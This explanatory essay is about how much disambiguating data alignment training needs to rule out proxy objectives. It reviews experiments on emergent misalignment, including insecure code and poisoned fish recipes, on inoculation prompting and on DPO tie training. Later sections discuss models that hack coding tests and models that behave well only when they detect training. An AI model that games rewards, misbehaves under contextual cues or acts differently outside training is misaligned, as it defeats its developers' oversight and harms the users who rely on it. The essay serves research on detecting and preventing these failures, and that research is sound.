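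### Choosing between rules the network has already learned

In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) trained one network to produce several rules and then used a few labels to choose between them. If all the cows in the training data stand on grass and all the camels on sand, one rule might classify by animal and another by background. One labeled image of a cow in a desert is enough to tell which rule is right.

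The network has a shared body and several output layers, called heads, each of which makes its own prediction. Training uses labeled ambiguous data together with unlabeled data in which the features vary independently. For heads *f*₁ to *f*ₙ, it minimizes:

Σ L_label(*f*ᵢ) + λ₁ Σ I(*f*ᵢ; *f*ⱼ) + λ₂ Σ L_balance(*f*ᵢ)

The first term makes every head fit the training labels. In the second term, I is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabeled data, or how well one prediction can be predicted from the other. The third term is optional and discourages a head from giving every unlabeled example the same label. λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the last two terms.

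Penalizing mutual information between the heads works better here than rewarding disagreement. If one head always gave the opposite of the other's answer on the unlabeled data, both would still rely on the same feature. Their mutual information would be high, because either answer could be predicted from the other. If one head classifies by the bird and the other by the background, their mutual information is zero when birds and backgrounds are combined at random.

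Lee and colleagues tested this on bird photographs after removing all the counterexamples from the labeled training data. A network with two heads, with 16 labels used to choose between them, reached 82.4% worst-group accuracy. Standard training scored 7.0%. Just Train Twice and Group DRO, which had no counterexamples to give more weight to, scored 26.5% and 47.1%. Two networks trained separately in the ordinary way reached only 36.0%, even when labels were used to choose the better one, because both had learned the surface rule.

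On the bird photographs and CelebA, choosing between heads with 4 labels gave better results than either adding 128 counterexamples to standard training or retraining the last layer on 128 balanced examples.

Choosing takes so few labels because the network has already learned the intended rule. The Bayesian learner in the earlier example needed 20 bits of evidence because it started by strongly favoring the surface rule. Here the developer treats the two heads as equally likely to be right, so one bit is enough. Lee and colleagues select the examples on which the heads disagree most. With two possible labels, exactly one head is right on each such example. If the better head is right on 90% of them, one label identifies it 90% of the time, and a majority of five labels 99% of the time.

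They also derived the number of randomly chosen labels that is enough to find the best of *N* heads:

*m* = 2 (ln 2*N* − ln δ) / Δ²

Here δ is the acceptable probability of choosing the wrong head, and Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the next best. With two heads, a δ of 5% and a Δ of 0.5, the formula gives 36 labels. With 20 heads it gives only 54, because the number of labels grows with the logarithm of *N*. Lowering Δ to 0.1 has a much larger effect, raising the number for two heads from 36 to 877.

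The small number of labels does not include the unlabeled counterexamples. In the bird experiment, about half of the unlabeled photographs had the wrong background, and the heads could not have learned to differ without those mismatched photographs. The method therefore needs fewer labels, but it still needs a large pool of unlabeled examples on which the rules disagree. The developer must label the selected examples correctly but does not need to know the surface rule in advance.

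The two-head method also requires one of the heads to learn the intended rule. In a harder task, each image combined four pictures, any of which was enough to predict the label in training. Four heads recovered the easiest feature with 99.4% accuracy. For the hardest, the best head reached only 53.4%, barely above guessing, although a network could have learned it with 68.7% accuracy. Group DRO did better than the two-head method on one of the four CelebA tasks (83.7%, compared with 67.1%).

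The gain was small in a more realistic medical task. A network learning to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays may rely on the drain that doctors insert to treat them. For patients without a drain, the method raised the AUC from 0.717 to 0.737, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

### Requesting the unwanted behavior during training

Liu and colleagues used "inoculation" to mean training a network on a small number of challenge examples. In inoculation prompting, the developer instead leaves the answers in the training data unchanged and adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behavior. After training, the model runs without that instruction.

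In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned to do both. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example, the fine-tuned model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish without capitalizing.

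The modified data still fit two rules, "always write in Spanish" and "write in Spanish when told to", because every training example includes the instruction. The method therefore relies on inductive bias to favor the second rule. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish answers less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change its general behavior.

With the usual training loss, the push to raise the next word's score is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that word. An instruction that raises *p* from 0.01 to 0.95 would reduce the push from 0.99 to 0.05.

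Other experiments support this account. In a second 2025 paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues found that prompts work better if they elicit the unwanted behavior more strongly before fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues found that irrelevant prompts did not work. They also taught a model to associate invented personas with Spanish or capital letters. A prompt that relied on such an association worked only after the model had learned it.

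One of the four settings Wichers and colleagues studied is close to the problem of proxy objectives. Code that passes the available tests may be correct, or it may work only on those tests. Wichers and colleagues changed the training prompts to request code that works only on the given tests. Across the four settings, requesting the unwanted behavior during training reduced that behavior without much loss of the abilities the training was meant to teach.

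Tan and colleagues also applied the method to emergent misalignment, the spread of harmful behavior from a narrow area to unrelated ones. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this spread for three training sets, including one of insecure code. The models still learned the narrow behavior they were trained on, such as writing insecure code.

The developer needs no group labels or counterexamples but must be able to describe the unwanted behavior, and the model must already associate the description with that behavior. However, the model may learn a conditional rule, so the behavior can still appear in other contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with an inoculation prompt still gave misaligned answers under various system prompts, including a benign one. Tan and colleagues found that the system prompt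 "You write insecure code" could bring back broader misalignment, although it had not appeared in training and did not instruct the model to behave that way.

### Teaching the model a separate context first

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to avoid these unwanted associations by inventing a new token, a unit of text with no prior meaning. During midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, they trained a 120-billion-parameter model on about 300 million tokens of documents describing AI systems that misbehave only in a special mode, which the new token marks. They fine-tuned the model on harmful medical, financial and sports advice, with a system prompt that placed it in this mode, and then tested it without the token.

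The model gave misaligned answers to new questions of the same kind at a rate of 0.21, compared with 0.49 for a model that had the same fine-tuning prompts but no special midtraining. On six tests of broader misalignment, the average rate fell from 0.41 to 0.17. Harmless features of the training answers, such as being in German, still carried over to other contexts. But standard inoculation prompting reduced the harmful advice further and did about as well on the broader tests.

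Midtraining worked best in a reinforcement learning experiment that rewarded the model only for harmful advice. Misalignment rose almost to its maximum without inoculation. Midtraining on documents that covered several types of misbehavior kept it close to zero outside the special mode for every seed, while with inoculation prompting it spread for at least one seed. When the reward also depended on following formatting instructions, inoculation prompting did better, and adding such instructions to the test questions brought some misalignment back in the midtrained models.

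The method is also hard to tune. Of the amounts of midtraining documents tested, 300 million tokens worked best. With 10 million the method had little effect, and with 1.8 billion the rate of harmful advice was 0.38. Settings chosen for the 120-billion-parameter model worked inconsistently in a smaller model and only partly in a larger one.

Using a new token did not prevent the behavior from appearing in similar contexts. O'Brien and colleagues tested the fine-tuned model with system prompts that mentioned ordinary words instead of the token:

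| System prompt in the test | Harmful advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| "You are an AI assistant." | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| The same, "in sandbox mode" | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| The same, "in simulation mode" | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| The same, "in quarantine mode" | 0.51 | 0.37 |

Before the model was fine-tuned on harmful advice, its rate of harmful advice was 0.00 or 0.02 under all four prompts. Afterwards, the word "quarantine" alone brought harmful advice back to about the level of the model without special midtraining. A developer could try to prevent this by also training on safe answers under similar prompts. Those answers would be counterexamples to the rule the model had learned, so the developer would again need to know how many to collect and how varied they should be.

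## How much disambiguating data would alignment training need to rule out proxy objectives?

Alignment training is meant to give a pretrained language model the objectives its developers want, using examples of good answers, comparisons between answers, and rewards. "Give true answers" and "give answers that a rater approves of" favor the same answers on most of the data, so the second can serve as a proxy for the first. No published study seems to have measured how many counterexamples it takes to move a large model from such a proxy to the intended objective.

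The closest experiments mix good answers into harmful training data or add corrective pairs to preference data. These additions often had to make up at least 10% of the data, although the designs differ from a mixed-rate experiment. If the rates from the earlier experiments carried over to a million comparisons, ruling out each proxy would take between 1,000 and 100,000 counterexamples. Some proxies may be impossible to rule out this way, either because no available example contradicts them or because the examples that would contradict them are mislabeled.

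### Mixing good answers into harmful data

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 answers, varying the share that were bad to measure how emergent misalignment changed with that share. They then asked the model 44 unrelated questions and counted the answers that were malicious or that promoted illegal or unethical acts.

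With code, mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the 6,000 answers were insecure, so 1,500 good answers did not fully prevent the problem. With health advice, it was enough for 25% of the answers to be subtly wrong, so 4,500 good answers out of 6,000 did not prevent it.

These shares are far higher than those in MSGS, but the rest of the data here was bad answers, which are harder to outweigh than ambiguous examples.

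The order of the data also mattered. After training a model on 6,000 insecure answers, Wang and colleagues trained it further on secure code, and about 120 examples reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. The same amount of good health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced it to 0.5%. The 1,500 secure answers in the mixed data had reduced misalignment less. One likely reason is that the last examples in training have the most influence on the final model. Another is that GPT-4o behaved well before the insecure training, so the extra training only had to restore its earlier behavior.

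After 180 training steps, the repair had not returned some kinds of misbehavior to their original level on a broader set of tests. The model repaired with health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues warn that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to reverse.

They also looked inside the models with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. One feature, which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, grew stronger when only 5% of the training answers were bad, even though the misalignment score was still zero. A network can therefore change internally before behavioral tests detect any difference.

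### One mixture, two curves

*Conditional misalignment* varied the share of insecure code in a mixture with harmless chat answers. *Conditional misalignment* tested each model on the same questions with and without a system prompt that asked for the answer as a Python string. These are the rates of misaligned answers:

| Share of insecure code | Model | Without the coding prompt | With the coding prompt |
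|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Without the coding prompt, 10% harmless data looks like enough, but with the prompt, even 80% is clearly too little. The chat answers contradict the rule "misbehave everywhere" but provide little evidence about requests that look like coding tasks, so the model can still follow the rule "misbehave on requests that look like coding tasks". The number of good examples is therefore of little use unless we know which rules they contradict.

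Harmless data in the same format did not prevent this either. In another experiment, the training data were recipes, and only the fish recipes contained poison. When the fish recipes made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The harmless recipes were all for other dishes, so none contradicted the rule "misbehave when the subject is fish".

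Adding harmless chats after the insecure code worked better than mixing them in, but some misbehavior remained. After 10,000 harmless chats, GPT-4o misbehaved in 0.41% of answers with the coding prompt, about ten times its rate without the prompt.

The averages also hide that, on some questions, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and fell as the share increased. This pattern held across six training runs at each of three shares, so it was not just noise. A developer who measured only two or three shares could mistake a temporary dip in misalignment for a lasting improvement.

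Other experiments found less benefit from mixing. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) added unrelated chats to harmful financial, medical and sports advice. This reduced misalignment slightly in some cases but did not eliminate it. The subject of the advice mattered much more than the mixing. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) studies which individual examples cause the harmful behavior to spread.

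Comparing percentages across these studies is risky. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the measured rate depends on the model that judges the answers and on the threshold it uses. Fine-tuning can also make a model less capable, and a judge may score this as misalignment. Two models with the same rate may also be misaligned in different ways.

### Corrective pairs in preference training

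In preference training, a person or another model compares two responses to the same prompt, and the developer trains the model to favor the preferred one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this by adjusting the model's probabilities for the two responses. The preferred response is often longer or more flattering, so the model may learn to write long or flattering answers whether or not they are better.

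More comparisons of the same kind will not necessarily correct this. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) analyzed DPO in a simplified model that scores each response by a weighted sum of its features. They identified two ways a surface feature gains weight. It may predict the preferred response directly, as when longer answers win more often, or it may be correlated with the features that make an answer good and take over part of their weight. Both depend on the distribution of the data, not its size.

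Their remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ only in surface features. The developer picks the "winner" of each tie at random. If the model gives the longer response a probability *p* of winning, its average loss on a tie is:

loss = −½ [log *p* + log(1 − *p*)]

In the simplified model, the strength of the correction is proportional to |2*p* − 1|. A tie has no effect when the model being trained is indifferent (*p* = 0.5) and 90% of the maximum effect when it is 95% confident.

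Ties are evidence that length does not matter, but not evidence of what does. A counterexample, such as a short, accurate answer that beats a long, inaccurate one, would provide both. The number of ties needed is therefore only a rough guide to the number of counterexamples needed.

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, compared random ties with those on which the existing model was most confident. In the simplified model, they started from 1,000 ordinary comparisons and tested on pairs whose surface features were unrelated to quality:

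| Ties added | Share of the training data | Accuracy with random ties | Accuracy with selected ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 71.0% | 71.0% |
| 100 | 9% | 77.1% | 80.2% |
| 300 | 23% | About 80% | Not listed here |
| 500 (all available) | 33% | 81.1% | 81.1% |

Selecting ties instead of choosing them at random reduced the number needed by about two thirds. Similarly, a small neural network trained on 5,000 comparisons did better with 500 selected ties than with 1,500 random ones.

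Moya and colleagues also fine-tuned Meta's small language model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to recommend one of two hotels. The better hotel depended mainly on price, distance and star rating, but seven other details, such as the age of the building, were correlated with it in training. When they reversed those correlations in the test, accuracy was 74.6% with 500 random ties and 92.1% with 500 selected ones.

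A model that has learned to prefer *short* answers will also do well on a reversed test, where length predicts the worse response, so a high score can be misleading. The test in the table avoids this problem because a preference in either direction lowers accuracy.

The shares in the table are much higher than the 0.1% or 1% in MSGS, and one likely reason is noise. The intended rule gets every training example right in MSGS, but the intended features in these comparisons are imperfect clues to quality, so a model that also uses the surface features predicts the training labels better. Adding all 500 ties reduced the model's accuracy on data like the original comparisons from 86.0% to 84.2%. Real preference data are probably closer to this case than to MSGS, which is a reason to expect alignment training to need a larger share of disambiguating data than the grammatical experiments did.

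### A budget for a million comparisons

As an illustration, suppose a developer has a million comparisons and wants to rule out one known proxy. The required number depends on which experiment is the best guide, and on whether its share or its absolute number of counterexamples carries over:

| Experiment | Share needed | Number in the experiment | Needed if the share carries over | Needed if the number carries over |
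|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, irregular verbs against title case | 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Less pretrained models on the same task | 1% | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Agents in Cheese in the Corner | 10% | About 156,000 | 100,000 | About 156,000 |

The estimates range from ten counterexamples to more than a hundred thousand. The low end applies if a large language model already represents the intended objective and only has to start using it, as RoBERTa-base apparently did with irregular verbs. The high end applies if the model has to learn the objective from sparse rewards, as the maze agents did. Modern models have far more pretraining than any in the table, which is a reason to expect the low end. But "be honest" is a more complicated concept than "contains an irregular verb", and it may be much harder to extract than a proxy such as "sound confident".

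The developer would also have to measure the switch point on the actual model. Testing one proxy could show whether 1,000 counterexamples are enough to rule it out, but the MSGS results suggest that another proxy could easily need ten times as many.

### Many proxies at once

One counterexample can contradict many proxies, so a developer doesn't need a separate set for each. For example, ranking a short, blunt, correct answer above a long, flattering, wrong one that agrees with the user contradicts "be long", "be flattering" and "agree with the user".

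Suppose there are 1,000 proxies, and that each example has a 5% chance of contradicting any given one. After *n* independent examples, the expected number of proxies that no example has contradicted is:

1,000 × (1 − 0.05)ⁿ

With 200 examples, this is about 0.035, so there is probably no proxy left that fits all the data. The calculation is much less encouraging for proxies that examples rarely contradict. Here is the expected number left out of 1,000, for several chances of contradiction:

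| Chance that an example contradicts the proxy | After 200 examples | After 3,000 examples | After 1 million examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.035 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 134 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 980 | 741 | 0 |
| 0% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A single contradiction is also not enough to make a network switch. If each proxy needs at least 100 counterexamples, and each of the varied examples has a 5% chance of contradicting a given proxy, then about 3,000 examples would have about a 99% chance of providing enough counterexamples for all 1,000 proxies.

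If the share of counterexamples matters instead, the number of varied examples needed rises quickly. With the same 5% chance, 20,000 varied examples among a million comparisons would contradict each proxy in about 0.1% of comparisons. Reaching 1% would take 200,000. Reaching 10% would be impossible, because even if every example were varied, only 5% would contradict each proxy. The developer would have to choose examples that more often contradict the proxies that are hardest to rule out.

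The calculation treats contradictions as random, but the data contradict a proxy less often when it closely resembles the intended objective. For example, "say what an expert would believe after a day of checking" differs from "say what is true" only on questions such an expert would get wrong. The proxies that survive will therefore tend to be the hardest to notice in testing.

### What an audit can establish

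A developer might check whether the existing data already contain enough counterexamples to a particular proxy. Suppose an auditor examines 3,000 comparisons chosen at random and finds none. If the true rate were *r*, the chance of this result would be:

(1 − *r*)³⁰⁰⁰

The probability of finding no counterexamples falls to 5% when *r* is about 0.1%, so an auditor who finds none can be 95% confident that the rate is below that. A million comparisons could still contain almost 1,000 counterexamples, which might be enough to switch a well-pretrained model to the intended rule. An audit that finds nothing therefore does not establish that the data are ambiguous. It also does not cover proxies that the auditor did not check for, or counterexamples that the auditor failed to recognize.

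The same arithmetic applies to testing the trained model. If it behaves well in 3,000 random tests, its failure rate on inputs of that kind is probably below 0.1%. On other inputs the rate could be much higher, as it was with the coding prompt in the insecure-code experiment.

There is a further difficulty when the developer removes one proxy and the model shifts to another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a reward model, which is a network that predicts how people would rate an answer. To discourage long answers, they subtracted a penalty:

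adjusted reward = reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

The experiment used penalty weights (λ) of 0, 4 and 8, with four seeds for each. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. With λ at 0, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change.

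This experiment used a penalty instead of counterexamples, but counterexamples to a single proxy could have the same effect. If length no longer raises the reward, training pushes the model more toward other features that do.

Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful fix from one that shifts the model to another proxy or does more harm than good, even if the real quality of every answer is known. Training pushes the model to write new kinds of answers, which the fixed set may not include. The solution is to test answers from the trained model itself and measure several proxies at once, such as length, confidence and flattery. None of the 30 published methods they surveyed reported enough evidence to rule out a shift to another proxy.

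Measuring several proxies still requires listing them. The proof assumes a chosen set of features, so the recommended test can miss a shift to a feature outside that set.

### Do better models and varied data solve the problem?

Pretraining gives some reason to hope that alignment training would need little disambiguating data. If a model has already learned the concept of honesty, alignment training only has to select it, and the experiments on grammar suggest that this takes fewer examples as pretraining increases. Repairing GPT-4o took about 120 examples, which fits this view, especially since training on health advice also corrected behavior that came from training on code.

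GPT-4o had been through alignment training before the researchers damaged it. The 120 examples restored an objective that much more data had already taught it, so they may not indicate how many examples it took to teach that objective. Wang and colleagues also repeated the fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o without safety training. Before the fine-tuning, this version showed misalignment only in a few narrow areas. Some of the good behavior therefore does not depend on safety training, although this version had still been trained to be helpful.

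Models can also adopt a bad general objective easily. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for wrong answers, and it became misaligned on unrelated questions too. Because a reward carries little information, they concluded that the harmful behavior is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. A few mistaken rewards might then be as effective at selecting a bad objective as a few correct ones are at selecting the intended one.

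The other hopeful argument is that real training data are varied enough to contradict most proxies by accident. MNLI contained hundreds of unplanned counterexamples, and pretrained models learned from them. Alignment data cover far more subjects and kinds of request than MNLI.

Developers already use large and varied preference datasets, and models trained on them still flatter users and write overly long answers. These datasets must contain many accidental counterexamples, since people sometimes prefer a short or blunt answer. But the counterexamples don't remove length and flattery as proxies as long as both still help predict which response people prefer. To remove them, the data would have to make length and flattery uninformative, and a small number of exceptions won't do that.

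### Proxies that nobody has identified

Moya and colleagues made the ties in the experiments from a known surface feature, by replacing seven specific details of a hotel or removing the emojis from an answer. A developer who has not thought of a proxy cannot deliberately construct counterexamples to it.

A developer can select levels by regret, or choose between several output layers, without naming the proxy. The same is true of picking the ties on which a model is most confident, once the developer has a pool of ties. But each method still needs a source of suitable examples.

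A broad source of examples might be enough. The many-proxies calculation requires only that the examples vary in ways that separate the proxies from the intended objective, so nobody has to list the proxies. The argument's weakness is the assumed 5%, which nobody has measured for the proxies that matter in alignment. If a dangerous proxy differs from the intended objective only when a model controls a large company or a power grid, ordinary conversations will rarely or never contradict it. Simulated situations could supply some of the missing counterexamples, provided the model treats them like real ones.

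### Labels that fail where the rules disagree

In every mixed-rate experiment described so far, the counterexamples are labeled correctly. In alignment training, raters often find it hardest to judge the cases where a proxy and the intended objective disagree.

The objectives "say what is true" and "say what the rater will approve of" disagree when a false answer convinces the rater or a true one does not. In those cases, the rater prefers the false answer, so the label is evidence for the proxy, rater approval, and collecting more such labels makes the problem worse. This is a central difficulty in eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of training a model to report what it knows instead of what a person would believe.

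The Bayesian learner from the earlier example shows how sensitive the result is. Suppose it expects 1% of labels to be wrong, because that is the error rate on the ambiguous examples, but a larger share *w* is wrong when the rules disagree. The average evidence from each disagreement, in bits, is then:

(1 − 2*w*) × log₂(0.99 / 0.01)

The learner again needs 20 bits to overcome its initial preference for the proxy:

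| Wrong labels among the disagreements | Average evidence for the intended objective | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.5 bits | About 4 |
| 30% | 2.7 bits | About 8 |
| 50% | 0 bits | No number is enough |
| 100% | −6.6 bits | Each one strengthens the proxy |

If the proxy is exactly "what this rater approves of", the last row applies, because the rater's labels always agree with it.

Developers can improve the labels where it matters most. If a few thousand varied examples are enough, experts can spend hours on each one, or developers can choose questions whose answers a computer can check. A commenter on *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a LessWrong post, described a version of this idea. Suppose a quick judgment of quality is often mistaken, while a careful one has a correlation of 0.95 with real quality. Pairs that tie on the careful judgment can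 teach the model to rely less on whatever impresses a hasty rater. An author agreed in reply, but added that ties cannot improve the model beyond the careful judgment.

So better labels replace a crude proxy with a more accurate one. Whether that is good enough depends on the remaining errors. Random errors only weaken the evidence, but a model can learn to exploit systematic ones, such as experts overrating answers with many citations.

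Reinforcement learning has the same problem. Selecting levels by regret depends on a correct reward in the levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that real reward functions may be wrong in these unusual cases. If so, the procedure would select the levels where the reward is least trustworthy and train the agent on them. The researchers suggest that future methods might instead treat the goal as uncertain in rare situations and reward the agent for acting safely.

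### Proxies that depend on being in training

If a model can recognize training data, no amount of that data can contradict the proxy "pursue the intended objective during training, and something else afterwards." This proxy predicts good behavior on every training example, so it belongs in the row of the many-proxies table where the chance of contradiction is 0%.

A model could follow this rule only if it could tell the two situations apart. The insecure-code and fish experiments are evidence that models pick up on context without being instructed to. Training on fish recipes also affected answers about fishing trips, which suggests that a cue can extend to related subjects. Those models did not need to know that they were in training, because the format or topic of the request was enough.

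Those experiments also rewarded bad behavior in one context, so learning the distinction improved the models' reward. Ordinary alignment training does not intentionally reward misbehavior anywhere, so learning when to misbehave would not improve a model's reward. A rule should be harder to learn with a special condition than without one, and Soligo and colleagues found that a general behavior was more stable than a narrow one.

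This reply depends on inductive bias, since the data fit both rules equally well. It is also weaker if some training rewards are mistaken. A model rewarded for cheating on coding tasks has been trained to misbehave in one context, even if nobody intended it, and examples of good behavior elsewhere in the data may then hide the problem instead of removing it.

Developers can make the distinction between training and deployment harder to learn by taking training prompts from real use and varying their format. They can also test the model with cues from its training data, as with the coding prompt that revealed behavior the standard questions had not. Some differences will remain, such as references to events after training ended.
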